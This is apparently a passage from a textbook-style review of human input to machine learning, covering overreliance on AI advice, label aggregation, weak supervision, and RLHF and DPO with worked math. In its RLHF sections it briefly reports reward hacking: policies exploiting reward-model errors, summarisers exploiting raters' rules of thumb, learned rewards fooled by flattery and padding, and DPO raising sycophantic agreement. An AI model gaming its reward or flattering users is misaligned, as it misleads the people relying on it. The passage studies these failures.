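Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations might have this effect. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set up to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores, and nobody found out whether their answers were right. On average, participants made 0.6 helpful changes, in which they gave up a wrong judgement for correct advice, and 1.0 harmful changes, in which they gave up a correct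 judgement for wrong advice.

People who found the AI's reasoning clearer also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views of who was responsible, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful changes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people recognise bad advice but can also make them feel they no longer need to check it.

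This account is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not trust or a sense of responsibility. People who know little about cars might both trust the AI more and abandon correct judgements more easily. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful changes was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance with 200 participants.

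Researchers have tried several remedies for overreliance. In an earlier experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a model was than when they saw only its prediction. They also report on a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, who gave people a language model's answers to logic questions from a law school admission test. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the answers more appropriately. Other measures could reduce overreliance, but people took longer to decide.

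Matschak and colleagues propose asking people to record their own judgement before they see the explanation, warning them when an explanation may be imprecise, and making them justify any change of mind. They did not test these as remedies, but participants in their experiment still abandoned correct initial judgements, so forming a judgement first is not enough on its own.

### Practice and feedback

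People may need practice to learn when to trust an AI, but most experiments give them little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants were never told the right answers. Only ten studies had any condition with outcome feedback, and none compared participants with and without it.

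Berger and colleagues then compared each combination of person and AI, across the studies, with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse by 0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and better by 0.30 with both. The second estimate came from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

There is good reason to expect such a result. If a model's explanations often mention short employment histories, a loan officer can't tell whether that reason is sound without learning how the loans turned out. With that feedback, the officer might notice that the model is usually wrong about recent graduates, and then treat the reason as a warning. But the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the feedback itself.

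An experiment by Marusich and colleagues is some evidence against relying too much on feedback. Participants had six practice cases and were told the right answer after every decision, yet explanations did not improve their accuracy. This does not refute Berger and colleagues, because the experiment had no group without feedback, and 26 cases may be too few for people to learn when a model goes wrong.

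The bank's harder problem is that good feedback is scarce. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is delayed or noisy, and a loan may take years to default. Officers could practise on old loans with known outcomes, but those loans cover only the kinds of applicant the bank used to accept.

### Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

Chess is a better setting for learning from a model, because it is much easier to tell whether a move was good. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four top grandmasters.

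AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers used both to find concepts that people might not already know:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the activations along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with those along continuations that it rejected, and looked for a direction that separated them.
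3. They tested whether the concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where it applied. This student trained on some of the positions, and the researchers tested it on others.
4. They kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games.

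For a concept that AlphaZero tries to increase, the second step solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, favours directions that use few activations. The result is a concept vector like those for stripes or self-employment, except that nobody had to name the concept or supply examples of it.

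The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games eliminated 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests. The student network learned much less about a concept when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so its progress did not come just from seeing more good chess.

The grandmasters trained in the same way. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried again. In one position, most players would use the rook to capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. After the training, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

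This is evidence that people can learn something new from a model's internals through examples, without a verbal explanation. But the study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance. Some of their improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out, whereas the student network experiment could, because it included training on random positions.

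The measure of success was also agreement with AlphaZero, which makes sense only because AlphaZero is much stronger than the people who learned from it. A bank that trained its loan officers to agree with its model would need similar evidence that the model's decisions were better than theirs, because otherwise the officers might learn the model's mistakes.

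## Labels, rules and constraints supplied by people

Loan officers know things that the bank's model does not capture, such as which local employer is about to close. They can bring this knowledge into training by labelling cases, writing rules that label many cases at once, or stating constraints on what the model may predict.

### Combining raters of different accuracy

A rater is a person who supplies judgements for training. Raters make mistakes, so projects often collect several labels for each case and combine them. The simplest method is a majority vote, but Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that it treats all raters as equally reliable and independent of each other.

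Suppose three raters judge whether a payslip is genuine. One is right 90% of the time and says yes. The other two are right 60% of the time and say no. If half of all payslips are genuine, and each rater is equally accurate on genuine and forged ones, the odds that this one is genuine are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

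The probability of yes is therefore 0.8, although the majority says no.

The general version comes from Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers in 1979, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. It selects the label

$$\hat{y} = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\Big[\log d(k) + \sum_m \log A_m(v_m, k)\Big]$$

where $d(k)$ is the share of cases whose true label is $k$, $v_m$ is rater $m$'s answer, and $A_m(v_m, k)$ is the probability that this rater gives that answer when the truth is $k$. Separate probabilities for every true label allow for a rater who recognises genuine payslips but misses forgeries.

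Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so an algorithm estimates them together with the labels:

1. Start with a guess at each rater's probabilities.
2. Use them to compute how likely each label is for every case.
3. Treat the results as fractional labels and recompute each rater's probabilities from them.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

This looks circular, but the rates at which raters agree contain real information. For yes-or-no questions, if rater $i$ has accuracy $p_i$ and raters $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $r_{ij}$ of cases, then

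$$2r_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The accurate rater in the example agrees with each of the others on 58% of payslips, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and nobody needs to know which payslips are genuine. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 also fit the equations, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the raters are mostly better than chance.

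The rate at which two raters agree can't show which of them is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models using an algorithm that started from 400 human labels. Raters may also disagree because they want different things, and estimating their accuracy can't resolve that.

### Raters who copy each other

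If the third rater copies the second, their two votes provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds are 9 × ⅔ = 6 and the probability of yes is 0.86. Counting both votes gives 0.80, a small error. But if six raters repeated the same weak judgement, counting them separately would lower the probability to 0.44 and change the answer to no.

Copying does even more damage when the accuracies are unknown. The two copying raters now agree on every payslip, so the equations give them an accuracy of 100% and the good rater 58%. The combined label would always follow the copied vote. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example in which five sources are independent and 99% accurate, and five are identical and 50% accurate. A method that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the good sources as 50% and that of the useless ones as 100%.

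### Choosing which cases to label

Koh and Liang used influence functions to decide which existing labels to check. Active learning decides which cases to label in the first place. Suppose the bank has 100,000 unlabelled applications and can afford to have officers label 500. It trains a model on a few labelled cases, has the officers label the cases on which that model is least certain, retrains it, and repeats. Uncertainty sampling often measures uncertainty by entropy:

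$$H(x) = -\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log_2 p(k \mid x)$$

An application with a 0.5 probability of repayment has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 has 0.47 bits, so the officers label the first. With two classes, choosing the highest entropy is the same as choosing the probability closest to one half. With three classes, entropy can differ even when the top probability is the same. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.5 bits, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 1 bit.

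High entropy can mean that the model has more to learn about a kind of applicant, or that such applicants are unpredictable, in which case another label would help little. Training several models and choosing the cases on which they disagree helps to distinguish the two. Uncertainty sampling also misses cases that the model confidently gets wrong, and a batch of the most uncertain cases may contain many near-copies. Adding random cases helps to catch the confident errors, and choosing varied cases reduces the near-copies.

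*A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists measured gains from involving people in training, including 35% faster annotation when linking names in text to a database. *DALL* (2026) cites evidence that small models trained by active learning labelled text better than GPT-3.5 after experts had labelled only a little data. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

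### Rules that write the labels

An officer who labels applications one at a time may apply the same reasoning hundreds of times. A labelling function is a short program that encodes this reasoning. It takes a case and either returns a label or abstains. Snorkel, a system by Ratner and colleagues, uses labelling functions to create training data. One task was to find sentences in medical abstracts stating that a chemical causes a disease. One function for this task checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. It returns true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is absent.

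Snorkel runs every rule on every unlabelled case and estimates the rules' accuracies from their agreements, much as the Dawid-Skene method does for raters. It can also look for pairs of rules that depend on each other and allow for the dependence. The result is a probability for every label, and a classifier then trains on the expected loss. If the rules make "true" 80% likely, the loss for a prediction $p$ is

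$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.8$. Training therefore doesn't push the classifier to be more certain than the rules.

The classifier is useful because it can learn signs that no rule mentions. None of the 33 rules labeled a sentence about a muscle disease "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the trained network correctly marked it as true. On the whole task, the combined rules reached an F1 score of 38.5, the classifier 45.3, and a classifier trained on hand-made labels 47.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged cases are right) and recall (how many of the true cases the system finds). Training a classifier on the combined rules doesn't always help. On a task of finding married couples in news articles, the rules scored 57.4 and the classifier 54.2.

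Estimating the rules' accuracies is often less important than writing good rules. Ratner and colleagues show that weighting the rules changes little when few of them vote on a case, and that when very many vote, the majority is usually right. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of combining rules and found that simple majority vote was among the best. With 200 hand-labelled contract sentences, adding rules combined by majority vote raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.58, while one of the methods that estimate accuracies left it at 0.35.

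### How much expert time rules save

Ratner and colleagues taught 15 researchers to use Snorkel and had them write rules for the task about married couples. The participants spent 2.5 hours writing rules during a seven-hour day of teaching and practice. For comparison, the team trained classifiers on seven hours' worth of labels from online workers, at ten seconds per label. The average F1 was 30.4 with the rules and 20.9 with the labels, and the rules from 8 of the 14 participants who wrote them worked at least as well as the labels.

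The paper claims that experts build models 2.8 times faster. That figure equals 7 divided by 2.5, so it seems to leave out the time spent learning the system. Leaving out that time may be fair for someone who will use the system repeatedly. The experiment's task was to recognise married couples in news stories, which takes no expertise, so the experiment does not show how rules compare with labels from specialists.

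In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection to methods that learn from rules. These methods usually need some correct labels to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Without such labels, the methods they tested did no better than the rules' own labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained directly on the correct labels instead, about ten per class were often enough to beat a leading rule-based method at classifying text.

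Zhang and colleagues reply that the test tasks were too easy. On four of six older tasks, a model trained only on correct labels needed fewer than 200 of them to match a model trained first on rules and then on the same labels. On two new tasks, sorting bank customers' queries and product reviews, it needed more than 1,000. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the bank queries fall into 77 classes and 1,000 labels are only about 13 per class. At ten seconds each, someone could supply 1,000 labels in under three hours, and writing the 209 rules for that task also took time. Rules are easier to justify when a lawyer or doctor has to read each example carefully to label it.

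Some of the rules are poor. On a task about how chemicals affect proteins, labels from an existing set of rules were right only 55% of the time where the rules gave an answer. Zhang and colleagues consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience, changed the keywords, and made some rules take account of the distance between the chemical and protein names. This raised the share of correct labels to 63% and doubled the number of correct labels needed to match the results obtained with the rules, from about 800 to 1,600.

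### Language models as labellers and rule writers

Language models can now do much of this labelling. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave 13 language models the same written instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Online workers agreed with the researchers much less. The models tended to disagree with the researchers on the same texts that the researchers disagreed on among themselves.

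The researchers conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. This is reasonable for replacing one coder with one model, but a panel of models is not like a panel of independent people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth as

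$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models would bring it above 2.6. It was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent voters. The Dawid-Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

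Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. Kohli's panel of models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, but was wrong on 29 of those 319. With this method, people would have had to read the other 681 items and would still have missed about a tenth of the panel's 280 errors.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes weights that discount redundant agreement. Another remedy is to use different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses several categories of labelling function to find wrong answers in a benchmark for translating questions into database queries. The average correlation between functions from different categories was 0.081. This low correlation suggests that the functions don't duplicate each other, but it could also mean that many are weak, since accurate functions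 would often agree.

A language model can also write the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-writing models such as Codex to write labelling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a model labelled sentences and asks for rules of at most ten keywords or text patterns that are general enough to apply beyond those sentences. An expert can read and correct such rules more easily than thousands of separate labels. But if one model writes all the rules, they may share its errors, which would make their estimated accuracies too high.

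People still have to supply something to check the results against. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), a language model replaces the reviewer who accepts or rejects candidate labels, but people build the test set.

### Constraints in the loss or the architecture

A labelling function gives answers for particular cases, while a constraint limits which answers the model may give. Suppose a model reads loan applications and predicts that an applicant is fully retired with probability 0.8 and is starting a new job with probability 0.5. The constraint is that both cannot be true. If the two predictions are treated as independent, the probability of breaking this rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a suitable penalty is $-\log(1 - 0.4) = 0.51$. The penalty needs no labels, so the bank can apply it to every application. But a model can satisfy the rule by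 predicting neither, so training still needs some labelled cases.

The bank's rule that a higher income must never lower the chance of a loan is a monotonic relation, one that only ever goes in one direction. Suppose the data alone favour a weight of −0.2 on income, because a few high earners happened to default. With a squared penalty, training minimises

$$(w + 0.2)^2 + \lambda \max(0, -w)^2$$

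and settles at $w = -0.2/(1+\lambda)$. This is −0.1 for $\lambda = 1$ and −0.02 for $\lambda = 9$, so the model never quite obeys the rule. To guarantee it, the practitioner can write the weight as $w = e^v$ and train $v$, which keeps $w$ positive whatever the data contain. In a network with several layers, it is enough to keep every weight on the paths from income to the output at zero or above and to use activation functions that never decrease.

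Physical laws work in the same way. A warm object cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature $T$ and the room's, so a model that predicts temperature over time can receive the penalty

$$\left(\frac{dT}{dt} + c\,(T - T_{\text{room}})\right)^2$$

Under Newton's law of cooling, coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, with a cooling constant of $c = 0.05$ per minute, cools at 3 degrees a minute. If the model predicts a fall of 2 degrees a minute, the penalty for the mismatch is 1. Training can apply this penalty at times without measurements, so such laws help most when data are scarce. A law that a total stays constant can instead be built into the architecture, by having the model predict every part but one and subtract those from the total to get the last.

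A wrong constraint is most harmful when it is built into the architecture, because no amount of data can then correct it. If the constraint is a penalty of fixed weight, strong enough evidence can still outweigh it. The bank can test a doubtful rule by training a second model without it and comparing the two on applications kept out of training. If the unconstrained model is clearly better, the rule may be wrong.

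### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

An officer may recognise a forged payslip without being able to say how. Nakamura and colleagues describe this difficulty for text, where a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, gives everyone the same result but usually misses part of the concept. A reader's judgement captures more of the concept but varies between readers, partly because of poor instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

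Experts may find it easier to state rules when they have cases in front of them. Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in labelled examples before writing rules. They used 250 examples for product reviews and only 24 for unfair contract terms, where a law student wrote the rules.

Experts can sometimes write rules about text that accompanies the data. Radiologists would struggle to define an abnormal lung in terms of pixels, but they already describe X-rays in written reports. Ratner and colleagues worked with radiologists to write 18 rules about the text of these reports, then used the resulting labels to train a network that takes only the images as input. Its AUC, the chance of ranking an abnormal image above a normal one, was 72.0%, compared with 76.2% for a network trained on hand-made labels. The bank has no such reports on its payslips, so it would have to ask the officer to label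 the payslips.

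## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A loan officer can label a payslip as genuine or forged even if she cannot say how she recognises a forgery. Refusal letters have no such labels, because many different letters would be acceptable and some are better than others. To teach a model to write refusal letters, people could write examples, score the model's letters, or say which of two letters is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on comparisons.

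### Why people compare two outputs

Demonstrations require people who can do the task well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that people can hardly demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, though they can see whether it moves well.

Scores require people to keep to a fixed standard. An officer who gives a letter 7 out of 10 in the morning might give an equally good one 6 in the afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also had a program supply either comparisons or exact scores, to test whether comparisons are better for training even when the judgements contain no mistakes. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video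 games, neither was consistently better.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the chosen option is or why. People also can't judge everything a policy does in training, which for a robot may take thousands of hours of simulated experience. The usual solution is to train a reward model on a limited number of comparisons and use it to score the rest of the policy's behavior.

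### Fitting the reward model

The process starts with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example letters. For each prompt $x$, here a refused application, it writes two letters, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

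$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function that turned the tiny loan classifier's score into a probability. If two letters have the same reward, the model predicts that raters will split evenly. With a reward gap of 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-reward letter, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

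Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the letter that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the letter with the higher reward and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first letter, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1.

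Only differences between rewards affect this loss. Adding 10 to the reward of every letter for one applicant would leave all the predictions unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore shows only that a letter is better than one for the same applicant with a reward of 2, and both letters could still be bad.

### Training the policy under a penalty

The reward model's scores then become the policy's reward in training. The objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

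$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the policy gives every letter the same probability as the starting model does, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. The reward model was trained only on letters like the starting model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different letters. The penalty limits overoptimisation, in which training raises the policy's scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. It also helps to stop the policy from writing the same high-scoring letter every time.

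The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra derive it. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]
&= -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] \\
&= \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}\big)
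\end{aligned}$$

with

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^{*}$ add up to 1. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. Under this policy, each letter's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

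Suppose the starting model writes one of only two letters, each half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better letter's probability is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the best policy writes it 88% of the time. The objective confirms that going further would not pay:

| Share of better letters | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
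| 50% (starting model) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy writes the better letter more than 99.99% of the time. The raters preferred that letter only 73% of the time, so a small penalty turns a moderate preference into a near-certainty. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model writes the better letter only 1% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ writes it 7% of the time, which is one reason to fine-tune on good examples first.

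Developers can't use the formula directly in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible letter. They instead approximate $\pi^{*}$ with reinforcement learning, often using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward for each letter is $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which includes the penalty.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same formula to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving it for the reward gives

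$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

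Here $\hat r$ is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that writes the better letter 88% of the time has implied rewards of $0.5 \log(0.88/0.5) = 0.28$ for that letter and $0.5 \log(0.12/0.5) = -0.72$ for the other. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the better letter. If 73 of 100 raters chose it, direct preference optimisation (DPO) would therefore reach the same 88% as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning.

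Training on each comparison makes the preferred letter more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each comparison is weighted by the probability of the opposite choice under the policy's implied rewards. When those rewards differ by 1, each of the 73 majority choices has a weight of 0.27 and each of the 27 minority choices a weight of 0.73, so their total weights are equal. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

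Real datasets often have only one judgement per pair, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, even though a second rater might have disagreed. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to write the preferred letter. For example, if the preferred letter becomes half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

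In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker, because the available PPO model did no better than a base model without preference training. No model in the study had more than 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF, which helps explain why developers adopted it.

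### The experiments with robots and games

Christiano and colleagues showed that learning from comparisons could work for complex behaviour. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid from the policy and used only to measure its success. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison.

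With 700 comparisons per task, policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons, policies learned a good deal on most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. On Qbert, the policy never passed the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. Passing other cars by chance is difficult, and raters rewarded any progress towards it. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, so small differences between tasks mean little.

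The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so this part of the study does not show that outsiders could have taught the same behaviour.

Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. As a policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the early clips, where the reward model has to extrapolate. DPO on a fixed set of pairs may have a similar problem, since raters never see what the changed policy writes.

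### From summaries to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. For summaries they used 60,000, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the original. Raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting raters' simple rules of thumb. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. Developers can repeat the cycle with samples from the new policy.

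Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and the training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs.
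3. The fine-tuned model trained on the reward with PPO, using about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

Raters preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a few examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These comparisons include the effect of the written answers in the first stage. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on written answers 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the rankings added.

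The training also made the policy worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team greatly reduced these declines by mixing in some of the original next-word training.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose judgements it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The model may still have had room to improve, because the highest possible accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. It would be 72.6% if raters agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, but 84% if every pair were equally difficult.

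### The place of comparisons in current training

Developers now combine preferences with rewards that a program can compute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result replaces $r(x,y)$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, places this stage after preference training. It recommends a program's check over a learned reward because the learned reward comes from a model, which flattery and padding can fool.

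A program could check the figures in a refusal letter, but not whether the letter was tactful. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that reliance on human feedback is growing because many realistic language tasks lack reliable automatic checks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, but adds that they disclose little about how they use it. Both papers make these remarks as background, so the remarks are weak evidence of how many human comparisons go into a current model.

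Two published training recipes suggest that the number can be small. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, an open language model, which goes through fine-tuning, DPO and then verifiable rewards. For 125,000 of its DPO pairs, the preferred answer simply came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were conversations of several turns. The mathematics is the same as for human comparisons, but the preferences come from models. Preference training can also teach behavior that nobody meant to reward. The 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user) more than doubled after the DPO stage.

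*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese company's technical report on its language models, says the company has dropped conventional reward models, which are trained on large numbers of human judgements, for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself grades outputs using rubrics, and learns to grade from a small, varied set of human annotations. For tasks that are easy to verify, the company uses rules and test cases. The claim that this approach works better is the developer's own, and other companies may use different methods.

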